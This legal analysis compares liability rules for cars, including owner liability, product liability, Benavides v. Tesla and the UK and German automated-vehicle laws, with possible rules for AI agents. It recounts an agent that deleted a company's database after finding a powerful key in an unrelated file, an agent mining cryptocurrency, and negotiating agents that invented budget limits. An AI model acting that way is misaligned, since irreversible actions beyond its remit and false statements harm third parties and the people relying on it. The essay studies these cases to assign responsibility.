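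The keeper's strict liability stops at €5 million for injuries and €1 million for property. A victim who wants more must prove fault. For automated driving, the law doubles the injury limit to €10 million.

In 2026 Germany extended the rule to electric scooters. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (Bundesregierung, 2026), explains that a scooter's insurance plate identifies its keeper but not its rider, so victims often could not find the person whose fault they had to prove. Rental scooters were about a fifth of those insured in 2023 but caused about 40% of the harm to third parties. The government wanted the rental companies, which take most of the profit, to count accidents as a cost and add scooters only where the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm. It expected annual premiums of €25 to €35 to rise by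 only a few euros. The upper house let the law pass in September, according to dpa-AFX's *Opfer von E-Scooter-Unfällen sollen leichter an Geld kommen* (2026).

France's law of 5 July 1985, often called the Loi Badinter, covers any accident involving a motor vehicle. An injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger can claim against the driver or keeper without proving fault, and neither force majeure nor a third party's act is a defence. Such a victim loses the claim only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident, and children and the elderly have stronger protection. Injured drivers receive less if they were at fault. Compulsory insurance covers injuries without limit, and the insurer must make the victim an offer within eight months. The law's aims, as stated in its full title, are to improve the position of traffic victims and speed up their compensation.

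The choice of rule makes a large difference to the pedestrian, for example when the driver who hit her has no money or insurance and neither the owner nor any rental company was careless.

| Law | What a private owner who lent the car owes | What a rental company owes as owner |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent entrustment alone | Nothing | Nothing |
| California | $15,000 | Nothing |
| New York | $400,000 | Nothing |
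| Florida | Up to $350,000 | Nothing |
| Germany | The whole loss, paid by the insurer | The whole loss, paid by the insurer |
| France | The car's insurer pays the whole loss | The car's insurer pays the whole loss |

The Florida figure is the $100,000 cap plus her $250,000 of economic losses. In the American states, she might still collect from any insurance that state law requires a rental company to provide.

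### Is giving an agent access like lending a car?

A deployer, like a car owner, gives another operator the power to harm third parties for its own benefit, and can withhold or limit that power. Florida's treatment of disobedient drivers would fit the PocketOS incident quite well. By analogy, PocketOS could not defend itself against a rental firm's claim by arguing that the agent exceeded its task.

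Under German law, a car's keeper is not liable when someone uses the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, unless the keeper carelessly made that possible, for instance by leaving the keys in the car. If an outsider hijacked an agent, a similar rule would make the deployer's liability depend on how well it had guarded its passwords and tokens.

But the American rules apply only if the driver was negligent. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so a court may have no negligence to attribute to the deployer. It would have to invent a substitute, perhaps by asking whether a careful employee would have acted as the agent did. The German rule avoids this problem because the victim has to show only that the harm arose from the vehicle's operation.

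Deployers also know much less about their agents than owners know about drivers. An owner can ask to see a licence and can usually tell if a friend is drunk. Agents have no equivalent of a driving test, competence at one task is a poor guide to competence at another, and the supplier may change the model after the deployer has tested it. Few deployers would therefore be liable for negligent entrustment, other than those that had seen the same agent fail or had ignored a clear warning.

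Finding the keeper could also be difficult. Cars have number plates, but people may not know they are dealing with an agent, let alone whose it is, as Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that applies lessons from car law to agents, notes. Even with cars, ownership can be unclear. In *Michael Aurbach v. Angelina Gallina*, a jury found that a father owned or had the right to control the car his daughter drove, but a Florida appeal court preferred to base liability on legal title because that gave a clear rule. Agents have no register of title. The German test of benefit and control suggests that the deployer is the keeper of an agent running on the deployer's own computers. With a hosted agent, the deployer gets the benefit, but the builder or the model developer can change the agent or switch it off.

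AI agents and cars also cause different kinds of harm. Car statutes cover death, injury and damaged property, so a rule copied from section 7 would leave out pure economic loss, such as a business's lost bookings. Legislators who included it would find it harder to choose a cap. Insurers would also have more trouble, because one bad model update could cause losses at thousands of deployers on the same day, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently and usually hurt a few people in one place.

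### What a keeper rule would change

A keeper rule for agents would make the deployer strictly liable to third parties and require it to carry insurance. The European Parliament proposed something similar for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. In the earlier example of a possible $1,000,000 loss, a deployer that can pay would take its $500 precaution. For a firm like PocketOS, the precaution might be moving its keys and backups. The deployer would also have a reason not to use agents for jobs where the likely harm outweighs the benefit, which is what the German government wanted from scooter companies.

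A low cap on liability would remove most of this incentive. If the loss were property damage and California's $5,000 limit applied, the precaution would save the deployer only $10 a year.

Insurance matters most for a deployer with few assets. With only $100,000 to lose and no insurance, the deployer in the example skips the precaution. If it must buy full cover at a price equal to the expected loss, it pays $10,000 a year without the precaution and $8,000 with it, so spending $500 on the precaution is worthwhile. This works only if the insurer can check that the deployer has taken the precaution. If everyone pays the same premium, the deployer again has no reason to take it, although victims still get paid.

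The model developer and the agent builder would owe victims nothing under the rule, but insurance premiums might still give them a reason to reduce harm. If insurers knew that a developer's extra testing cut the expected loss by $4,000, they could charge deployers using its model $4,000 less, and those deployers would gladly pay the developer the $1,500 the testing costs. Car insurers can compare car models using years of claims, but insurers would probably have much less data on agents, which are newer and change faster.

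The other route is for the insurer to pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that in Germany, such claims against manufacturers of automated cars often fail, because insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty in complex software and have limited access to the data. Had a keeper rule covered lost business in the PocketOS incident, PocketOS's insurer would have paid the car rental firms. But unless that insurer could recover from Railway or Anysphere, the rule would have given neither company a reason to make deletions safer.

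Interface would instead divide agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and it would shift towards developers as users lose control. This would put more pressure on the firms that can change the agent's behaviour. But a customer can often run the same agent with or without approval at each step, so its level may depend on a setting the deployer chose. A court would need a record of that setting and of the agent's actions before deciding who should pay.

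## What car manufacturers and operators of self-driving cars answer for

Owner liability helps the victims of careless drivers, but it does much less for people hurt by a fault in the car. American courts made manufacturers liable for those injuries in steps over about half a century. Those steps matter more now because the maker of a self-driving car supplies the driving as well as the car.

### From Buick's wheel to the crash itself

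In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to Donald MacPherson, who was hurt when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and his car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Under the older rule of privity, a careless manufacturer generally answered only to its own customer, here the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that some products are reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly. If the maker of such a product knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker owes them a duty of care. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but it was still responsible for the finished car, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood.

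An agent builder that buys a model from another company is in a position similar to Buick's. By this reasoning, Anysphere could not defend itself by pointing out that Anthropic had trained the model inside Cursor. But Buick could have found the flaw by looking at the wheel, whereas even thorough tests of a language model miss failures. Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could also have sued the wheel's maker, the counterpart of the model developer. Later courts allowed claims against makers of defective parts.

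MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court held Chrysler liable without proof of carelessness after a new car's steering failed, and it refused to enforce the disclaimer in the sales contract. California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to injured bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), reasoning that they need more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car and choose its maker.

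Courts also began holding manufacturers liable for injuries in crashes that the car had not caused. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a steering column into the driver's head. General Motors argued that the column had not caused the collision. A federal appeals court ruled that because collisions are foreseeable, a manufacturer must take reasonable care to make them less harmful and owes damages for the extra injury caused by a bad design, a principle lawyers call crashworthiness. The same reasoning would suit a claim against Railway, because its delay on deletions would have made the agent's mistake reversible, even though it would not have prevented it.

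### *Benavides v. Tesla*

SAE, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system also watches the road under set conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, and the person takes over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within those conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

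In April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Autopilot held the car to 45 mph until McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, while the car kept steering itself. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

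McGee accepted that driving safely was his job. His admissions and most of the evidence about the car appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to a jury. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never braked. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. According to the plaintiffs' experts, Cadillac's rival system already prevented drivers from using it outside its intended roads.

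The plaintiffs also criticized how Tesla kept drivers attentive. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in about three months, one of them on the fatal trip. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his access.

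Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. Experts had testified that Autopilot made drivers complacent, so a jury could find that McGee's inattention was a foreseeable result of the design. The link between Autopilot and his inattention was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that nobody could know for certain whether he would have.

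In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the total loss at about $129 million, of which $70 million was Angulo's. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, so Tesla owed $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.5 million to Benavides's estate (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had already settled with both for an undisclosed sum. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

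Dividing the fault cut Tesla's bill to a third of the loss, but punitive damages then raised it to almost twice the loss. Economists sometimes defend punitive damages when many similar harms never lead to a judgment, because a firm that pays only occasionally has too little reason to take care. But Florida law requires conduct far worse than a poor design. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) cited a standard of recklessness equivalent to manslaughter and a Florida appeals court decision that rejected punitive damages on what Tesla called a materially identical record.

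Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida caps most punitive awards at three times compensatory damages, and part of the dispute is whether to count only Tesla's share of those damages or the whole loss. A cap based on Tesla's share would be about $128 million and cut the punitive award by more than a third, while one based on the whole loss would be about $387 million and leave the award unchanged. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

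Business groups supporting Tesla argue more broadly, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding three more: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They say manufacturers would respond by offering fewer such features. This is a fair point about braking, because a car that brakes for more hazards will also brake for imaginary ones and may be hit from behind. It is much less persuasive about limits on where Autopilot works, because Tesla had itself warned drivers not to use it on some roads, and a software limit would have enforced that warning.

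The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. In September Tesla settled a lawsuit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). It is unclear whether that lawsuit was *Benavides*. If it was, the Eleventh Circuit will probably never rule on the questions above.

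Although it is only one jury's verdict, the case is a warning to agent builders that rely on human approval. A coding agent may ask permission so often that its users approve everything without reading it. If the builder's logs record this, a lawyer could use them much as the plaintiffs used McGee's strikeouts.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at a phone. A county prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

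The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it found many faults at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer drove. It had also cut the crew from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining person paid attention.

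The two cases are hard to compare directly because the Arizona prosecutor was applying criminal law. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so it did pay, although no court ruled on whether it had to. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. An employee who watches an AI agent make hundreds of changes an hour could easily be blamed in the same way.

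### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain tried to settle these questions before self-driving cars arrived. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car driving itself hits a pedestrian, the car's insurer must compensate her. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but she doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. If she stepped out without looking, she may get less.

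After settling the injured person's claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was legally liable to her, such as a manufacturer whose software was defective. The insurer must still prove that liability under ordinary law. The Act therefore moves the difficult lawsuit from an injured person to a company with lawyers, engineers and many similar claims.

The policyholder also has an incentive to keep the car's software up to date. If an accident happens because an insured owner skipped an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety, the insurer must still pay the pedestrian but can recover the money from the owner. The policy may also exclude the owner's own injuries. A similar rule for agents could penalise a deployer that ignored a security update while ensuring that its victims are still paid.

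The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for approving self-driving vehicles. To be approved, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each approved vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, which is usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. This company must have enough money to meet its obligations, and it answers to the regulator for the vehicle's driving throughout its life. A licensed operator takes on further duties for journeys with nobody in charge on board.

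The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must still take over after a proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For companies, the Act relies mainly on fines, orders to fix problems and suspension of approval, with criminal offences for those that hide safety information. Interface therefore slightly overstates the manufacturer's or developer's liability when it describes them as directly liable for the driving offences.

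The 2018 Act's liability rules took effect in April 2021, but they apply only to cars that the government recognises as self-driving. Interface noted in April 2025 that no such cars were on British roads. In June 2025 the government said it would allow trials of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and put the whole 2024 Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Germany: the keeper pays, with a technical supervisor

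Germany built on its existing Road Traffic Act, which since July 2021 has allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas. The keeper remains strictly liable for injuries and property damage. Because there is no longer a driver whose fault the law can presume, the Act creates the role of technical supervisor. This person, usually in a control centre, can switch the vehicle off and approve a manoeuvre when it gets stuck.

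The supervisor does not have to watch every vehicle continuously, and is liable only for proven carelessness. The keeper must arrange for the supervision, maintain the vehicle, store its operating data and buy insurance that covers the supervisor too. The manufacturer has separate duties, including showing that the vehicle is secure against hacking. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the supervisor would be a named employee of the deployer with the power to stop it. That employee would help only if the agent paused before doing something irreversible, which PocketOS's agent did not do.

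### Three proposals for a new system

American scholars have proposed more thorough changes. Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues that cars running the same software in effect have the same driver, so a court can rely on the record of the whole fleet, which is better evidence, instead of asking whether one car behaved reasonably in one crash. Under this proposal, a design would be reasonably safe if testing showed the cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones. The manufacturer would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk through an insurance premium based on that risk. It would stay strictly liable if the software malfunctioned and, with some qualifications, if someone hacked it, but it would not pay for crashes that happened while the system was working as designed.

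Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would make manufacturers pay for those crashes as well. Their *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) argues that tests for defects will become expensive and arbitrary when the alleged defect is a choice made by software. They propose that once highly automated vehicles make up a quarter of registered vehicles, manufacturers should pay for all bodily injuries arising from the automated vehicles' operation. In exchange, under a bargain similar to workers' compensation, victims would lose the right to sue the manufacturer in tort and would receive only limited awards for pain and suffering.

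The differences are clearest when nobody can prove a defect. Suppose a self-driving car hits the pedestrian from the earlier example, whose $400,000 loss included $150,000 for pain, and neither she nor anyone in the car was careless.

| Rule | What she receives |
|---|---|
| American product liability | Nothing from the manufacturer |
| British Act of 2018 | Her whole loss as a British court would value it, from the insurer |
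| German keeper liability | Her whole loss as a German court would value it, from the keeper's insurer |
| Geistfeld | Nothing from the manufacturer, if its fleet met the safety standard and the system worked as designed |
| Abraham and Rabin | $250,000 and a limited sum for pain, from the manufacturer |

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) proposes a liability rule meant to strengthen incentives to reduce accidents. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each side loses $100,000. If strict liability makes each side pay for the other's loss, each ends up bearing only $100,000 of the $200,000 total, so both have too little reason to choose safer cars or travel less. Payments between the two sides cannot make both bear the whole loss, so Shavell would have each pay its $100,000 to the state instead. Each side would then also bear its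 own loss, and so face the full $200,000.

The drawback of Shavell's rule is that victims have to rely on their own insurance. That may be acceptable for car owners, most of whom already have some. It would be a poor rule for the drivers in the PocketOS incident, who created no risk and probably had no insurance against a deleted booking. The rule would make more sense where two companies' agents harm both companies by dealing with each other. Such cases could become common, since IMDA expects agents to work across company boundaries.

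### Can agents be graded like cars?

Interface proposes levels for agents based on the range of tasks they handle, whether the user or the system decides when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools. It treats the user as roughly "in charge" up to Level 3, although in its summary liability starts to shift at that level. It suggests that strict liability may suit Level 5, where the agent has very open access and people have few chances to step in. One advantage is that builders would have a reason to add approval steps and other controls, because a less autonomous agent would expose them to less liability.

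*Benavides* shows that liability can't be inferred from a car's automation level alone. Autopilot was at Level 2, where SAE's guidance gives the human the job of watching the road, but the jury still put a third of the fault on Tesla. The level defines the human's job but doesn't establish whether the product made that job realistic.

One company usually puts the finished car on the market, and the British Act of 2024 names a responsible entity before the car goes on the road. Interface can't easily copy this advantage of car law because many firms are behind an agent. It groups the upstream firms together as "developers" and suggests that they should often be jointly responsible. This helps a victim who cannot tell which of them made the mistake, but it leaves the division of liability between them to later lawsuits or contracts. The group may also leave out firms that matter, such as Railway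 in the PocketOS incident. IMDA's list of parties also includes platform providers, which supply the systems that others use to build agents.

The other difficulty is that an AI agent may do many different tasks. Geistfeld's "twice as safe" standard is usable because driving is one activity, with a fairly short list of things that can go wrong and a human record to compare with, measured in crashes per mile. IMDA gives the example of OpenClaw, a personal assistant meant to handle a wide variety of jobs with broad access to the user's device. It might rename some photographs and then make a payment. A single safety standard for the whole agent would be too strict for the photographs or too lenient for the payment, and there is no obvious unit, like the mile, for measuring its error rate. Interface accepts that measuring an agent's autonomy is still an open research problem.

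Interface also points out that agents have no official approval like the one in the British Act, which lets passengers reasonably trust a self-driving car. The deployer chooses an unapproved agent and decides what to use it for, so Interface would keep the deployer liable for that choice. Freeing deployers from liability because an agent is highly autonomous would reward them for giving up control.

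The comparison with cars works best for a narrow agent that one company sells for a fixed job, such as handling refunds for online shops within a spending limit. The seller controls the agent's tools and the limit, and can compare its error rate with human staff's. A legislature could reasonably require the seller to register as the company answerable for the agent, as Britain requires for self-driving cars. If a shop connected the agent to its payroll system, the seller would no longer control the whole product, and the error rate on refunds would be a poor guide to the risk.

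## Treating the agent like an employee: vicarious liability

Many AI agents do work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, fixing code and ordering supplies. When an employee carelessly harms someone while doing such work, the employer usually pays, even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee well. American lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". If courts applied it to software, a deployer would be liable for its agent's mistakes, and the victim would not have to work out which company's engineering had failed.

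### When an employer pays

The person who caused the harm must be an employee, must have committed a legal wrong such as negligence, and must have done so within the scope of the job.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, sets out the test for who counts as an employee in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. A worker is an employee if the employer controls the "manner and means" of the work, or has the right to control them, even if it rarely uses that right. A business that hires an independent contractor, such as an outside plumber, pays for a result and lets the contractor choose the method, so it is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court applied this exception to Barclays, which had sent job applicants to a self-employed doctor for medical examinations. The court held that the bank was not vicariously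 liable for the sexual assaults that many of them alleged.

An AI agent does not fit neatly into the category of employee or independent contractor. Its deployer can write its instructions, narrow its permissions and stop it at any moment, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. But the deployer cannot see how the model reaches a decision and often cannot keep up with its work. Chang, writing about software that screens job applicants, argues that customers keep enough control if they can reconfigure the software, audit it, override its decisions or end the contract. Some American courts require much closer control of an employee than of other agents, so a deployer could argue that it had hired something like a contractor. The test is whether the deployer has the right to control the agent, even if it doesn't use that right. If only actual control counted, a deployer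 could reduce its liability by supervising less.

An employer is also not liable if the employee was not doing the employer's work at the time. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge distinguished a servant who takes a detour while on his master's business from one who is on "a frolic of his own". An employer can still be liable when the employee disobeys instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer's written instructions forbade it. The company was liable if he had been trying to win business for it.

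By that standard, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing its job, because it was trying to clear an obstacle to its task. IMDA mentions an agent that began using computer processors to mine cryptocurrency, which is a better candidate for a frolic. Even then, a court might doubt that software can have private business, and might hold the deployer liable because the deployer supplied the access.

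An experiment in *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, suggests that shortcuts may be more common than frolics. An agent had to build a server program despite deliberately introduced problems, such as missing software or corrupted settings. In 50 trials it often changed its method but never switched to a different goal. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and an AI coding tool designed and ran it with little human direction. If the pattern holds generally, deployers could seldom use the frolic exception. Gervais and Nay add that a broad standing instruction may widen the scope of an agent's "employment", which gives deployers a reason to write narrow ones.

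### Whose employee is it?

When one firm lends a worker to another and the worker injures a third person, courts use the borrowed-servant rule to decide which firm was the employer at the time. The leading English case is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver negligently injured a man. The loading firm could tell the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, although its contract described the driver as the loading firm's servant.

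An agent builder resembles the harbour authority and a deployer resembles the loading firm, because the deployer chooses the task but the builder has largely settled how the agent will carry it out. On this reasoning, Anysphere, not PocketOS, would be liable for the deletion, and a clause in Cursor's terms making the customer responsible would not defeat a driver's claim. The comparison is strongest for a hosted agent that the builder can still update or switch off. If the deployer runs its own copy, the builder looks more like someone who sold a crane.

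Under the Restatement, liability depends on which firm was better placed to prevent the injury. The builder could therefore be liable for a missing approval step, and the deployer for an exposed key. A court may also decide that both firms were in control. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two firms liable for the same worker, who had damaged a sprinkler and flooded a factory, and split the liability equally between them.

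Splitting liability equally between the builder and the deployer would work fairly well in the earlier example of a possible $1,000,000 loss. The builder would spend $900 on its precaution to save $1,500, its half of the expected loss avoided, and the deployer would spend $500 to save $1,000. The total cost of precautions and remaining expected losses would be $6,400, compared with $8,500 if only the deployer were liable. The model developer would still do nothing, unless a court treated it as a third employer because it had trained the "worker".

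### Software cannot commit a wrong

Respondeat superior assumes that the agent has done something legally wrong, because it adds the employer's liability to the employee's own. But an AI agent, unlike a car's driver, owes nobody a duty of care. *Law-Following AI* says that modern law always addresses its commands to human beings, and that it protects even animals by giving people duties. A court that applied the doctrine literally would therefore have to find a breach by one of the people or firms involved with the agent.

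In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) reply that the law often ignores what an actor was thinking. Negligence law compares a driver with a reasonable person, and good intentions are no defence. They propose judging AI programs by similar objective standards and argue that a business should owe no less care when it uses an AI agent than when it uses a human one. For PocketOS, a court could ask whether a reasonable engineer would have deleted a storage volume without checking what was on it. A reasonable engineer plainly would not have, so PocketOS would be liable to the car rental firms, subject to the usual limits on pure economic loss.

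Some wrongs require a guilty state of mind. An American politician suing for libel must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If an AI produced the statement, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. They argue that the higher bar for suing human speakers protects their freedom of speech, which a program does not have. Under their approach, a newspaper could be liable for an AI's mistake even where it would not be liable for the same mistake by a reporter.

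But Ayres and Balkin are not consistent about whose conduct a court should judge. In some places they would judge the program's conduct. The deployer would then pay for every act that falls below the standard, however careful it had been, just as an employer pays for an employee's negligence. In other places they would judge the care taken by the people behind the program, and they say that a language model that makes up accusations of crime is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist. A deployer that had taken every reasonable precaution would then owe nothing. This second approach is negligence or product liability, and under it victims would lose the main advantage that the employment analogy gives them.

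Anat Lior, the law professor who spoke to Axios, chose the first version in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). Lior treats the AI as an agent and holds the person or firm behind it strictly liable as the principal, so victims would not have to prove the principal was careless. The analogy doesn't settle which of several firms is the principal.

Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center prefer to compare AI systems with dogs. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that they would classify systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. Owners can be liable for a dog's bite even though a dog cannot be negligent, so the comparison avoids the need to find a wrong by the AI system itself. It works less well for an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed, which the researchers liken to a fox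 with no owner. Gervais and Nay point out that firms choose an AI system's objectives and design, whereas nobody engineers an animal. A rule that considered only the owner's liability would not account for those choices.

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the agent a legal person. A court would weigh how independently the agent acted, whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky its setting was. The approach matters most for wrongs such as fraud. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, Gervais and Nay's agents invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. A court using these factors could attribute such a false statement to the firm that sent the agent to negotiate.

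Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) caution in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test. The factors also do little to divide a loss. Gervais and Nay say that responsibility should follow what developers, deployers, integrators and users each control, but they offer no way to turn that into shares of the loss.

### What courts have decided

The best-known decisions about AI output do not rest on vicarious liability for software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after travelling. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held Air Canada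 liable for its own failure to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. Lee and colleagues note that the decision does not bind American courts and came from a simple consumer dispute. The airline owed the passenger a duty as its customer, so the case would not much help a claimant with no such relationship to the company.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI summaries of search results. Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users know AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which again treats the output as the company's own. If the ruling stands, the financial effect could be large. Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10% would mean 16,000 faulty summaries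 a second, though most would be harmless. But Google both develops the model and runs the search engine, so the court did not have to choose between firms.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, but these two decisions do not go that far. It is fairly easy to attribute the words on a company's website to the company, but harder to say that PocketOS itself deleted its database when nobody there had asked for or approved the deletion.

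The agent in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) is a company, although the case is sometimes cited as one about AI agents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be liable as such an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

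Vicarious liability would have made the employers pay for Workday's wrong, but here any liability Workday has is for its own conduct. Judge Lin tested this by imagining a vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

The case shows how a court could hold a supplier directly liable, but it depends on the statutes' words "any agent", which most torts lack. Even under these statutes, Chang would exclude a vendor that supplies a database and does not score applicants. No court has found that Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let older applicants across the country join the age claim, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 the judge also allowed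 claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that the ruling again made Workday answerable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. In July the judge refused to allow an early appeal, and Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) that the parties were still gathering evidence.

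### Whose knowledge counts

Sometimes liability depends on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when programs deal with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine had failed to update some security credentials, so its system lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that a contract should not stand if one side made a mistake and the other knew it.

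The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen an obvious error. That test is close to Ayres and Balkin's approach because it does not depend on what anyone actually thought.

Both programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules. IMDA doubts that the majority's test applies to AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer considered. It would also be unclear whose knowledge a court should examine, since the model developer, the agent builder and the deployer all shape what an agent does. Firms could then disclaim knowledge simply because the agent had surprised them. The dissenting judge's test would prevent this, but it would make traders less sure which bargains a court might later undo.

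### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers model developers, agent builders and deployers.

The statute bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, but it does not make anyone vicariously or strictly liable. Lee and colleagues explain that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. If a California court heard a claim over PocketOS's database, Anysphere could not use the barred defence, but it could still argue that PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it, or that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would search an unrelated file for it. The second argument comes close to the defence that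 the statute bars, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

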